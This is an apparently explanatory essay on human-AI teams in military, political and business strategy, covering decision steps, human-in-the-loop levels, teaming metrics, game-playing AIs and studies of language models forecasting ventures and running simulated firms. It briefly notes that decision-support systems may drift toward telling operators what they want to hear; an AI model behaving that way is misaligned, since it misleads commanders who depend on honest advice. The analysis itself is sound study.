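# Superhuman AI in strategic, military and political decisions: what human-AI teams can and cannot safely deliver

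## What strategic decisions are and what a human-AI team is

Strategic decisions are high-stakes choices with long-lasting effects. People make them under uncertainty, often against opponents who adapt, and cannot easily reverse them. Armed forces, governments and firms are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into these decisions, and AI systems now do better than human experts on some of the tasks that feed into them. The usual arrangement is still a human-AI team, in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, observes that such teams are the most common arrangement in military practice, even where the equipment is highly autonomous.

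In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander has until dawn to stop the enemy from moving supplies across a river bridge. Her planning software offers three courses of action, the military term for worked-out plans a commander chooses from. She can destroy the bridge with missiles tonight, seize it with infantry at first light, or leave it standing and block the road ten kilometres beyond it. The software ranks the missile strike first, with an 80 per cent chance of stopping the supplies for a week, against 60 per cent for the infantry assault and 55 per cent for the roadblock. The commander may choose any of the three, or none.

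Her software is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends a decision but does not formally take it. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such systems as tools that display, synthesise or analyse information or propose options, and adds that they often influence the human decision significantly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* (2026) that these systems structure the decision before the human enters it. For example, by the time the commander sees three plans, the software has already dropped all the others.

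Some decision-support systems contain a large language model, an AI system that learns from text and produces text, including plans, forecasts and advice. Older planning tools mostly computed one kind of answer each, such as a route or a fuel requirement. A language model can write about any part of the problem, and its prose is about equally fluent whether or not it is good at that part. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that since these models arrived, developers have begun to advertise decision-support systems that would act on battlefield data as well as analyse it, which is more than "support" usually means.

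### The steps of a decision

The commander's decision has eight steps: framing the problem, gathering information, generating options, forecasting their results, evaluating those results, choosing, carrying out the choice, and reviewing how it went. In practice, staffs move back and forth between these steps. Engineers often divide the process into fewer steps. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing it, and propose that designers decide separately how far to automate each function. They also warn that automation changes what people do and can add coordination work, so automating one step usually changes the steps around it.

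Framing means deciding what the problem is. A staff member entered the goal "stop the supplies for a week", and the software ranked plans against it. If the staff had entered "stop the supplies and keep the bridge for our own advance next month", the missile strike would have ranked last. Ranking software takes its goal as given. A language model can do a little more. It can draft alternative statements of the problem or list the assumptions behind the one it received, which a person can then accept or reject.

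At the gathering step, an AI system can merge more sources than any staff could read in a night. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions satellite images, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. Generating options is partly a search problem, and software can run through thousands of combinations of units, routes and timings and discard those that break a rule. But it can only search combinations that its designers gave it a way to represent, so if they left out offers of a local ceasefire, none of the three plans will include one.

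Forecasting estimates the likely results of each option, using simulation or patterns in past cases. The 80 per cent figure means that, across many forecasts given that probability, about eighty in a hundred should come true, so the outcome at one bridge on one night cannot confirm it.

Judging how much each outcome matters is different from predicting what is likely to happen. Suppose the staff give 100 points to stopping the supplies, and subtract 10 for the loss of the bridge, 20 for the casualties of an infantry assault and 5 for the trouble of a roadblock. The missile strike then scores 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, the assault 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 and the roadblock 0.55 × 100 − 5 = 50. Now the commander learns that civilians need the bridge to leave the town, and she raises the deduction for losing it from 10 to 40. The strike drops to 40 and the roadblock ranks first, though no forecast has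 changed. An AI system can do this arithmetic, show how far the ranking depends on the weights, or estimate weights from commanders' past choices, but none of this establishes whether the weights are right.

The commander may then take the plan with the top score, a choice software can make instantly, or distrust the scores and choose something else. AI systems can help carry out the decision by drafting orders, steering vehicles and watching for departures from the plan. They can also help review it by comparing forecasts with results and adjusting the model. The review is always incomplete, because the commander never sees how the other two plans would have turned out.

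### What makes a decision strategic

When a quartermaster reorders fuel because stocks are low, the decision is routine because a mistake does little harm, the next order can correct it, no opponent is trying to thwart it, and the result is clear within days. Destroying the bridge, as described so far, is a tactical decision rather than a strategic one. Lives depend on it and the enemy will react, but most of the effects stay within the battle, and the commander knows by the next evening whether the trucks have stopped.

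If the bridge also carries rail freight for a neighbouring country that has so far stayed out of the war, the same missile could bring that country in. No later order can undo the strike, the neighbour's government will respond to what it thinks the strike means, and it may take years to learn whether the strike was wise. The decision now differs in its stakes, its reversibility, how opponents adapt to it and how slowly feedback arrives, even though the officer's rank and software are still the same.

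Scholars of business strategy define strategic decisions in a related way. *What Makes a Decision Strategic?* (Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger, 2018) identifies them by their interdependence with other decisions made at the same time, with other actors' decisions, and with decisions made at other times, rather than by how important people think they are. A carmaker's new factory is strategic on this view because its value depends on which models the firm builds, how much capacity its rivals add, and what the factory will let the firm do later. Van den Steen's *A Formal Theory of Strategy* defines a strategy as the smallest set of choices that best guides the rest, and examines how irreversibility, uncertainty, and the number and strength of a decision's interactions affect whether it is strategic. Both accounts put less emphasis on stakes than military usage does. The definition here must still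 include stakes, because they determine how much harm an error can do.

These traits also affect what AI can do. AI systems generally perform better with well-defined goals and representative data, as the ICRC points out, both of which armed conflict tends to lack. Opponents deceive and change their behaviour to avoid being predicted, so data from before a conflict can lose their value soon after it begins. If results take years to arrive and each case is nearly unique, there are also few examples with known outcomes for training an AI system or for checking its decisions or a general's.

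### Superhuman at a stated task

"Superhuman" means better than the best human experts on a stated task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a system that beats experts who have ten minutes and a summary may lose to the same experts when they have a week and can call other people.

Kahn describes a very narrow task. When a US Navy F/A-18 takes off from an aircraft carrier by catapult, the pilot keeps both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even elite pilots do, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The computer does this part of carrying out the decision very well, but it doesn't help decide whether the aircraft should fly or against whom.

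An AI system's skill can be just as uneven inside a single planning tool. Developers can train and test a system thoroughly at a step where past cases are plentiful and each has a clear right answer, such as spotting vehicles in images. Tests of how well it generates options are less precise, because the records don't include good plans that nobody thought of. It is unclear what a superhuman score would be at the valuing step, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how many soldiers a week's delay is worth.

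Excellent performance at one step also gives only limited protection to the whole decision. The ICRC warns that where several systems feed one planning process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. If five steps each come out right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all five come out right only about 77% of the time (0.95^5). Making one step perfect raises that to about 81%. These figures are only illustrative, because real errors are seldom independent and people sometimes catch them along the way. But they suggest that even if a system is superhuman at forecasting, the claim that it will lead to a better decision needs separate support.

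### Forms of teaming and the loop

A person and an AI system can share the steps of a decision in several ways. In the most limited arrangement, the system only supplies information, for example by finding vehicles in images or summarizing a thousand intercepted messages. An AI adviser, like the commander's software, proposes options and may rank them. An AI critic looks for faults in a plan the commander has already drafted. This order may be an advantage, because a commander who has already worked through the problem can compare the system's output with her own analysis.

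The system can also be an agent that acts unless vetoed. In the bridge case, it would select the missile strike at 03:00 and launch at 03:10 unless the commander stopped it. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of such arrangements, and PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, gives a revised version with eight levels. At the low levels, the computer suggests options. At level five it chooses an action and performs it if the human approves, at level six it performs the action unless the human disapproves, and at level eight it does everything alone. If the commander can't respond because they are asleep, overloaded or out of radio contact, the strike is blocked at level five but goes ahead at level six.

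Any of these arrangements can become a human-AI learning system, in which each side changes over time in response to the other's behaviour and to results. The commander learns which kinds of forecast tend to fail and overrules those more often. If the software trains on her choices, it shifts towards plans she is likely to accept. Those plans may be more useful, or only more agreeable to her. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list a tendency to produce what operators want to hear among the possible failures of such systems.

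Writers on military AI usually sort teams by whether the human is in, on or out of "the loop", a general name for a decision-making process (DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody intervenes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons: semi-autonomous weapons (in the loop), human-supervised autonomous weapons (on the loop) and fully autonomous weapons (out of the loop).

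The match is looser for advice than for weapons. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected. A commander who approves the top target on a list compiled by software may have selected it or merely consented to it. The directive does little to settle which, because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover decision-support systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* also finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall.

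The same hardware can also be labelled in different ways. The Just Security article describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. The company has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The label can overstate how much control the human has. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous, on the ground that the supervision was too limited to matter.

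Some defence writers would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether. Contributors to War on the Rocks, an online defence publication, object that it falsely implies continuous human oversight. Kahn argues that "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security because the person may suffer from automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine despite contrary evidence. Critics who consider approval alone insufficient call for meaningful human control, which requires that the person approving a decision have the information, time and power to decide otherwise. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) keeps the loop but adds a position "near" it, from which people continuously influence framing, thresholds and intent. This allows for people shaping a decision at steps other than the final yes or no. For most purposes, it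 is more informative to ask who does the work at each step and what happens if the person does nothing.

### Standards for judging a team

Research on such teams commonly uses two standards of performance. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) defines human augmentation as the team doing better than the human alone, and human-AI synergy as the team doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. If H, A and T are the scores of the human, the AI system and the team on the same task, augmentation means T > H and synergy means T > max(H, A).

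Suppose a planner working alone makes the right call in 60 cases out of 100, the software alone in 80, and the two together in 75. The team shows augmentation because it does better than the planner alone, but not synergy, because it does worse than the software alone. An evaluation that never tested the software by itself would have reported the gain of 15 cases and missed the loss of 5. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review by the same three researchers that updates itself as new experiments appear, uses both measures.

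Whether a human-AI team should be judged by augmentation (outperforming the human alone) or synergy (outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone) depends on the alternatives. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. They argue that where the AI could work alone, most people implicitly expect synergy, since otherwise they would use whichever of the human or the AI performs better.

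Both standards usually compare average performance, which can hide a team's worst errors, and those matter most in strategic decisions. Safety is therefore a third standard, which measures how bad a team's worst errors are and whether anyone can catch them in time. Suppose two teams each make a hundred decisions. One makes ten errors, each of which causes a day's delay. The other makes four errors, one of which draws a neutral country into a war. The second team is more accurate, but its worst error is far more harmful. Human commanders working alone also make terrible mistakes, so a team's failures should be compared with those of the alternatives rather than with a requirement that it never fail badly.

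Whether anyone can catch and correct an error depends on both the team and the action. Before the action, someone needs a reason to doubt the output, information that did not come from the same system, and enough time to use it. After the action, correction depends on whether the choice is reversible. The commander can lift a roadblock in the morning, but she cannot restore a bridge destroyed by a missile. A team that cares about safety might therefore prefer a roadblock with a 55 per cent chance of stopping the supplies to a missile strike with an 80 per cent chance. That preference would look like a mistake on a score that counts only whether the supplies stopped.

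## Strategic tasks on which machines outperform people

Machines first beat human strategists at games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and programs for Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II reached or passed the level of top professionals between 2016 and 2019. More recent tests cover business decisions and political forecasting. These tasks are closer to real strategy than games are, but the human competitors are usually weaker and the results are more mixed.

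### How machines came to win at games

A chess program looks ahead by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. At the end of each sequence, it applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who is winning. It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks its best move, to find the move with the best guaranteed result. Deep Blue's formula was crude by a grandmaster's standards, but the machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

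Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, and nobody could write down a good formula for who is ahead. AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, handled both problems with neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated the chance of winning. To decide which line to explore next, programs of this family follow the move with the highest value of

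Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result in the search so far, P is the network's initial rating of the move, N is how often the search has visited the position, n is how often it has tried this move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The search favors a move if it has done well so far, or if the network rates it highly and the search has barely tried it.

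AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), learned only by playing itself, starting with random moves. In each position, its search found better moves than the network would have picked alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner. The improved network then made the next searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Researchers have since found positions that even superhuman Go programs badly misjudge.

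Poker adds hidden information. A player who bets only on good cards reveals her hand, so she has to mix her actions unpredictably. Poker programs search for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. One method tracks regret, which is how much better each alternative action would have done. Suppose a program playing rock-paper-scissors chooses rock against paper and loses a point. Paper would have drawn, one point better, and scissors would have won, two points better. The program adds these regrets to a running total and chooses its next move in proportion to the totals, playing paper with probability one-third and scissors with probability two-thirds. Over many rounds against a copy of itself, its average strategy approaches one-third for each option, which no opponent can exploit.

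Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, used a refined version of this method to beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker in 2017. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. That guarantee doesn't hold with more players, but another program, Pluribus, still beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

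In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then submit their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to their promises. Self-play alone works badly here because a program can learn conventions that human allies wouldn't understand, so Meta's Cicero (2022) also learned from records of human games. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and used those predictions to choose its own. A language model then wrote messages that fitted the plan. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game, which is strong but not superhuman.

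These games all have fixed rules and a known score, and apart from Cicero's negotiations with people, the programs could practise them without limit. The rules let a program work out what can follow from each move, the score identifies the better result, and practice supplies millions of examples. *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compares chess, Go and StarCraft with business strategy feature by feature. It concludes that the games have complexity, irreversible commitments and rivals who respond, but not uncertainty or novelty. A general can't fight the same war repeatedly to find out what works, and the rules may change during the war.

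### Picking winners among new ventures

Large language models made a different kind of test possible, because they can respond to a description of an unfamiliar problem without practising on it first. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that the models of the time could generate and evaluate start-up strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. However, the models' evaluations were scored by how closely they agreed with those of expert investors, so a model that shared the investors' mistakes would have scored well.

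*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by people and models with the outcomes of 30 live technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where entrepreneurs ask the public to fund new products. All the projects were American, sought at least $10,000 and had launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the results. The forecasters made their predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive before the outcomes were known.

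Everyone worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out how much money each project had raised so far. Each of 19 models compared each of the 30 projects with every other, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons per model. For each pair, the model wrote an analysis and then predicted which project would raise more. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by their number of wins.

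The researchers also divided the 870 comparisons among 346 managers, who made three each, and pooled the answers into a single ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects themselves. They worked on paper and on camera, so that they couldn't consult an AI system.

The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly, about 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the predicted order is the reverse of the real one. The formula is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's predicted and actual place. If five ventures finish in the order A, B, C, D, E, a forecaster who predicted B, A, C, E, D misplaced four of them by one place each, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Another who predicted B, D, A, E, C has Σd² = 14 and ρ = 0.3. The first forecaster put eight of the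 ten pairs in the right order, and the second put six.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' pooled ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |

The last column shows how much money a forecaster's five top-ranked projects raised, as a percentage of what the five projects that raised the most brought in. Random picks would average about 19 per cent.

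The best model's lead over the managers in rank correlation would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063) because there were only 30 projects. Seven of the 19 models did no better than that investor, including two of Anthropic's Claude models that scored well on general tests of ability, so a firm couldn't have relied on a model's reputation to choose a good forecaster.

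Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also tends to overstate its skill, since some of its lead may be luck. Csaszar and colleagues ran the models again on 26 other projects, this time without human forecasters. The correlations were somewhat lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of GPT-5 were again among the strongest, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

The managers' overall ranking was close to random, but their top five picks captured as much value as those of many good models. The projects raised from $10 to $481,926, so an investor needs to spot the few big successes and can ignore the order of the failures. On the value captured by the top five, the measure closest to an investor's interests, the crowd of managers beat all three investors and roughly matched the machines.

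The study shows that some language models forecast better than experienced people on this task, but it does not show that they are superhuman. The three investors were current students or recent graduates, and the managers' ranking combines judgements from people who each saw only six projects. Csaszar and colleagues also point out that nobody knows who the world's best strategic forecaster is. They found no gain from combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's.

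They suggest that the models did well because a model can weigh many weak clues at once, draw on a huge range of earlier product descriptions, and judge more consistently than a person from one comparison to the next. The tournament doesn't show how much each of these matters. It also favoured the models, because tidy written summaries leave out whatever an investor might learn from meeting the founders or handling the product.

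### Running a simulated company

Ranking ventures takes a single judgement about each pair, whereas a company's managers make commitments year after year, and each one limits what they can do next. To test language models on this kind of linked decision, Allen and McDonald connected 34 of them to Back Bay Battery, a simulation that business schools use to teach strategy. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80 per cent of revenue, and a newer technology brings in the rest.

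Each year the model received the same sales figures, customer data and market news as a human player. It returned 14 numbers covering prices, sales forecasts and research spending. Around year four, sales of the old batteries fall whatever the player does. The new technology can replace them, but only after several years of steady investment. Players who ignore it can earn good profits and still end with a weaker company, while those who invest too quickly run out of money. The simulation can also dismiss a player for repeated losses or badly missed forecasts.

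Because teaching notes for the exercise are public, the researchers disguised it by renaming the company, the technologies and the markets. They asked six models how to win the original, "Back Bay Battery", and four gave detailed, consistent descriptions that matched public teaching materials. None gave relevant advice about the renamed version.

Allen and McDonald scored each run on total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, weighted equally. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly. Several later models beat the average of 249 MBA students, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o3-mini came first. But GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were newer and stronger on most other tests, fell below the student average. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made high profits from the old batteries but underfunded the new ones. In one run, GPT-5 proposed pausing all research on the new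 technology because it would take too long to pay off.

The default instructions didn't specify what the models should maximise. An owner who wanted cash now and planned to close the business later might have preferred GPT-5's approach, so part of its low score reflects the researchers' choice of weights. But when the researchers told the models to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5 improved only slightly. This small change in the stated goal did change which models did well, and it hurt o3-mini, which overspent on the new technology and lost its job early.

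Allen and McDonald acknowledge that the students are also an imperfect comparison. The students played unsupervised, and their course covered the same problem that the simulation poses. They were well-trained beginners at this exercise rather than the best human experts. The last model runs date from December 2025, so the apparent decline may not apply to systems released since.

A 2024 experiment found a similar weakness. heise online's *AI as boss* describes how researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people play the chief executive of a car company in a simulation of the US market. The players, who were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, tried to raise the company's market value without being dismissed by a virtual board. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the same game, and the researchers compared it with the two best students and the two best managers.

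GPT-4o led on almost every measure, including product design and cost control, but the board dismissed it sooner than any of the students. It had pursued growth and profit so hard that it could not withstand a sudden market collapse like the one during the Covid-19 pandemic. The best students had grown more cautiously and kept room to adapt. The mistake was not unique to AI, since the bank's managers also made it and lost their jobs faster than the students.

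Cambridge Judge Business School concluded that AI can do better than human chief executives in data-driven tasks such as product design but falters during unpredictable disruptions. The evidence is thin because it comes from one model in one game, which the researchers' own start-up designed, according to Entrepreneur. GPT-4o scored above the student average in the battery simulation, so the same system can look like a capable manager in one simulated company and a reckless one in another.

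### Forecasting political events

Forecasting tournaments score predictions about politics much as the Kickstarter study scored predictions about ventures. Organisers publish questions with a closing date and a definite answer, such as whether a particular government will fall by December, and entrants give probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect to do best by stating the probability they believe.

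Language models have caught up quickly at forecasting. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger et al., 2024) combined the forecasts of twelve models on 31 yes-or-no questions and found no clear difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. But expert forecasters were more accurate than every model in the first results from ForecastBench, a continuing test by Karger and colleagues that uses questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

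The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup on current events, in which an AI system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in summer 2025. Reports of the first AI win in a seasonal Cup appeared in September 2026. The win is a milestone, but one season is weak evidence that a system is superhuman. In a large field the winner usually needs luck as well as skill, and a single surprise in world politics can decide several questions at once. Consistently finishing near the top over many seasons would be stronger evidence. Even then, the comparison would be with the people who entered, not with experts such as government analysts who have secret information.

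### How far the results carry over

More than half of the Kickstarter campaigns closed within two weeks of the predictions, and tournament questions usually resolve within months. Back Bay Battery simulates eight years, but a student can finish it in an afternoon and start again. In contrast, it may take years to tell whether a strike like the one on the bridge was wise. Longer horizons also leave more time for shocks like the one that ended GPT-4o's run as chief executive.

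The tests also gave participants a fixed set of options. None of the Kickstarter forecasters had to think of a product, and a player in the battery simulation can't sell the company or buy a rival. Choosing well from a list is useful to a commander with three plans, but it reveals little about whether a fourth would have been better. Experiments in which software drafts plans for the US Air Force come closer to testing the ability to devise new options.

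Kickstarter's backers had no reason to prove the forecasters wrong, either, but an enemy does. If he learns that the commander's software favours missile strikes on bridges, he can move his supplies by ferry and leave the bridge as a decoy. The forecast then fails because someone acted on it. Libratus could cope with clever opponents because the rules of poker limit their possible moves, so it could prepare for all of them. Nobody can list every move an enemy might make in a war. The business simulations don't test for this problem because, as Allen and McDonald note of Back Bay Battery, competition arrives as news items and falling prices rather than as rivals who respond to the player. The business tests therefore have some of the real novelty that the games mostly lack, but not the games' adaptive opponents.

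All of these results depend on a score that everyone can check. Kickstarter publishes how much each project raised, but Csaszar and colleagues call this an incomplete measure of a venture's performance, and a well-funded product may still never reach its buyers. They recommend the models mainly as a first filter for people who must screen many proposals in a standard format, which seems about right given their evidence. A government deciding whether to enter an alliance has only one case to judge, with no standard format and no agreed score.

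### The dispute over whether AI can do strategy

Scholars disagree about whether these gaps are temporary. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rival positions in short essays that grew out of an August 2025 conference debate.

Csaszar argues that AI can outperform people at strategy if researchers make strategy verifiable. A learning system needs a signal that tells it whether it is improving. In chess, wins and losses provide that signal, but strategy mostly lacks one. He proposes to build signals from prediction tests with known outcomes, expert comparisons of human and AI plans, and tests of abilities such as causal reasoning. In his design, one AI agent proposes a plan, another criticizes it, and others simulate competitors and customers, while the system searches through huge numbers of alternatives. As in chess, searching at that scale could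 make up for a rough evaluation of each option.

Each proposed signal measures something slightly different from good strategy. Csaszar suggests, for example, predicting how share prices react to a company's announcement. That reaction reflects what investors believed on the day, which may have little to do with what the strategy was worth ten years later. Expert ratings have the same problem as the 2024 study, in which agreement could be shared error. A system trained on such signals would become good at whatever they measure. Csaszar seems aware of this risk, because he would use AI where results are verifiable and feedback is quick, and keep human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak, a test by which most strategic decisions still need people.

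Felin argues that AI cannot do strategy because it recombines patterns from the past, whereas a strategist needs a new theory of what could cause a better future. He imagines a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, and says it would have labelled Galileo's astronomy wrong because that was the view in nearly all its training texts. Most educated people in 1633 would have given the same answer, so the example shows only that the model would lack Galileo's exceptional insight, as most strategists do. Felin also claims that language models can offer nothing useful about the future beyond a summary of how their training data discuss it. That is hard to reconcile with the Kickstarter results, in which several models ranked new ventures far better than chance.

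A 2025 study by Bonelli found that venture capital firms that adopted data-driven tools became better at predicting the kinds of outcome found in past data. These firms also shifted towards companies resembling earlier successes and became less likely to back the unusual ones that turned into rare, major successes. The Kickstarter models found most of the big earners among 30 ordinary projects, but that result doesn't show whether they would recognise a company unlike any before it. A good average record may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model can support a strategy that depends on seeing value nobody else sees.

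Lakhani thinks that critics such as Felin compare AI with an ideal strategist who doesn't exist. Real executives work from rules of thumb and incomplete information, and much innovation combines existing ideas, which AI can do quickly and on a large scale. He cites a study in which experienced dentists missed 49 per cent of the problems they were looking for in X-rays. He thinks the fair test is whether AI improves people's work, though passing it wouldn't show that AI could do the job alone.

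The other contributors mostly want AI to work within a process that people direct. Hullman points out that language models can be surprisingly poor at noticing that information is missing, which is a serious fault when an opponent is hiding things. She expects them to learn routine decisions with plenty of past results, such as marketing campaigns, but doubts that anyone knows what the correct training examples would look like for major decisions that depend on innovation. Evans wants systems to show their users the competing arguments instead of a single polished recommendation, because organisations make better strategy when their leaders disagree about substance.

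Sako argues that people contribute most at the start, by deciding what the problem is. Search and prediction come too late if nobody has first asked whether it is the right problem to solve. She also separates the question of whether AI can do strategy from whether people should let it. Chatterji likewise expects organisations to keep people in the process because someone must answer for the outcome. Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further than he might expect in October 2025, when it appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article from the business school INSEAD.

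## Forecasts from machines, goals from people

Some language models already forecast certain business outcomes better than managers do, but a forecast alone doesn't settle what to do. The most common proposal for a human-AI team therefore splits the decision. The machine predicts what each action would lead to, and a person judges how good or bad each result would be. Decision theory combines the two in one rule, which is to choose the action a that maximises

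Σ p(s | a) × u(s)

The sum runs over every possible outcome s, where p(s | a) is the probability that s follows from action a and u(s) is the value of s. The machine supplies p and the human supplies u. People can check forecasts against events, at least over many cases, but they have no test for how bad a war is. Most people also want someone who is legally and politically accountable for the choice to make that value judgment.

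Suppose a government is in a crisis with a neighbour over an island. Its AI system forecasts that a strike has a 0.9 probability of ending the crisis and a 0.1 probability of starting a war, while waiting has a 0.6 probability of ending the crisis and a 0.4 probability of losing the island. If the leader values an end to the crisis at 0, the loss of the island at −10 and a war at −W, waiting scores 0.4 × −10 = −4 and a strike scores −0.1 × W. The strike is better only if W is less than 40. A leader who sets W at 30 should strike (−3 against −4) and one who sets it at 200 should wait (−20 against −4), though both have the same forecast and neither has made a mistake.

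A better forecast might not change either leader's mind. If the system's forecast halves the estimated chance of war to 0.05, the threshold rises from 40 to 80. That would change the decision of a leader who rates the harm of war at 60, but not the decisions of these two. For a leader who rates it at 1,000, the strike is worthwhile only if the chance of war is below 0.4 per cent. Telling a 0.3 per cent risk from a 0.5 per cent risk would take thousands of comparable crises, so when the stakes are highest, the rule can require more precision than any track record could confirm.

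### Why cheap forecasts might make people matter more

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that people become more important in war as machines take over forecasting. They compare prediction and human judgment to bread and butter, which people use together, so when bread gets cheaper, they buy more butter. Machine learning has made predictions easier to produce, but each one is useful only if someone has decided what the possible results are worth. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay gives the example of a weather model. It can estimate the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying it.

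Goldfarb and Lindsay set two conditions for AI to do well, good data and clear judgement about goals. In an earlier version of the argument, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sort military tasks by whether they meet them:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
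| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

An AI system with clear goals but poor data is dangerous because it pursues those goals based on false predictions. For example, an autonomous weapon might fire on civilians it has misclassified as combatants.

War tends to lack both good data and clear goals, as the ICRC also points out. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from a panel on the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. He argued that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy weapons, which the enemy could change on the day of battle, and that nobody could test the system realistically beforehand. Machine learning has replaced the methods he criticised, but it still depends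 on the future resembling the past. The article also finds it ironic to hope that AI will speed up war, since machine learning works best when what it has learned doesn't change quickly.

Where decisions are made depends on whether people can write their judgement down in advance. A general who can specify "if X, then do Y" can settle thousands of cases with one decision at headquarters. When every case has its own complications, someone has to weigh each prediction as it arrives, and authority moves down the ranks. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a lot of this case-by-case work. They think junior officers will have to understand the local politics, judge whether the data are reliable and reprogram the system when it fails. They also expect enemies to attack people's judgement through disinformation and moral controversy, and wars to become longer and less decisive as a result.

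This argument rests on economic theory and military history rather than measurement. It also shows only that good judgement becomes more valuable, not that anyone will exercise it. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say, in an abstract reproduced by The Living Library, that prediction and judgement are complements only "as long as judgment is not too difficult". A leader who has no idea how bad a war would be gains little from a more accurate estimate of its probability. Officers who receive a hundred forecasts an hour may also stop weighing each one. ANU's *AI, Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) lists four problems that AI could bring to decisions about going to war, the first being that it may displace human judgement.

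### An attempt to separate the two in 1975

The split also assumes that leaders already have values to enter into the formula. Lanir and Kahneman (2006) describe what happened when they gave a government the probabilities in *An Experiment in Decision Analysis in Israel in 1975*. Lanir ran a new research centre in Israel's foreign ministry, and Kahneman was a psychologist who later won a Nobel Prize. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, was mediating between Egypt and Israel, and Israel's foreign minister, Yigal Allon, wanted to know what would follow if the talks succeeded or failed.

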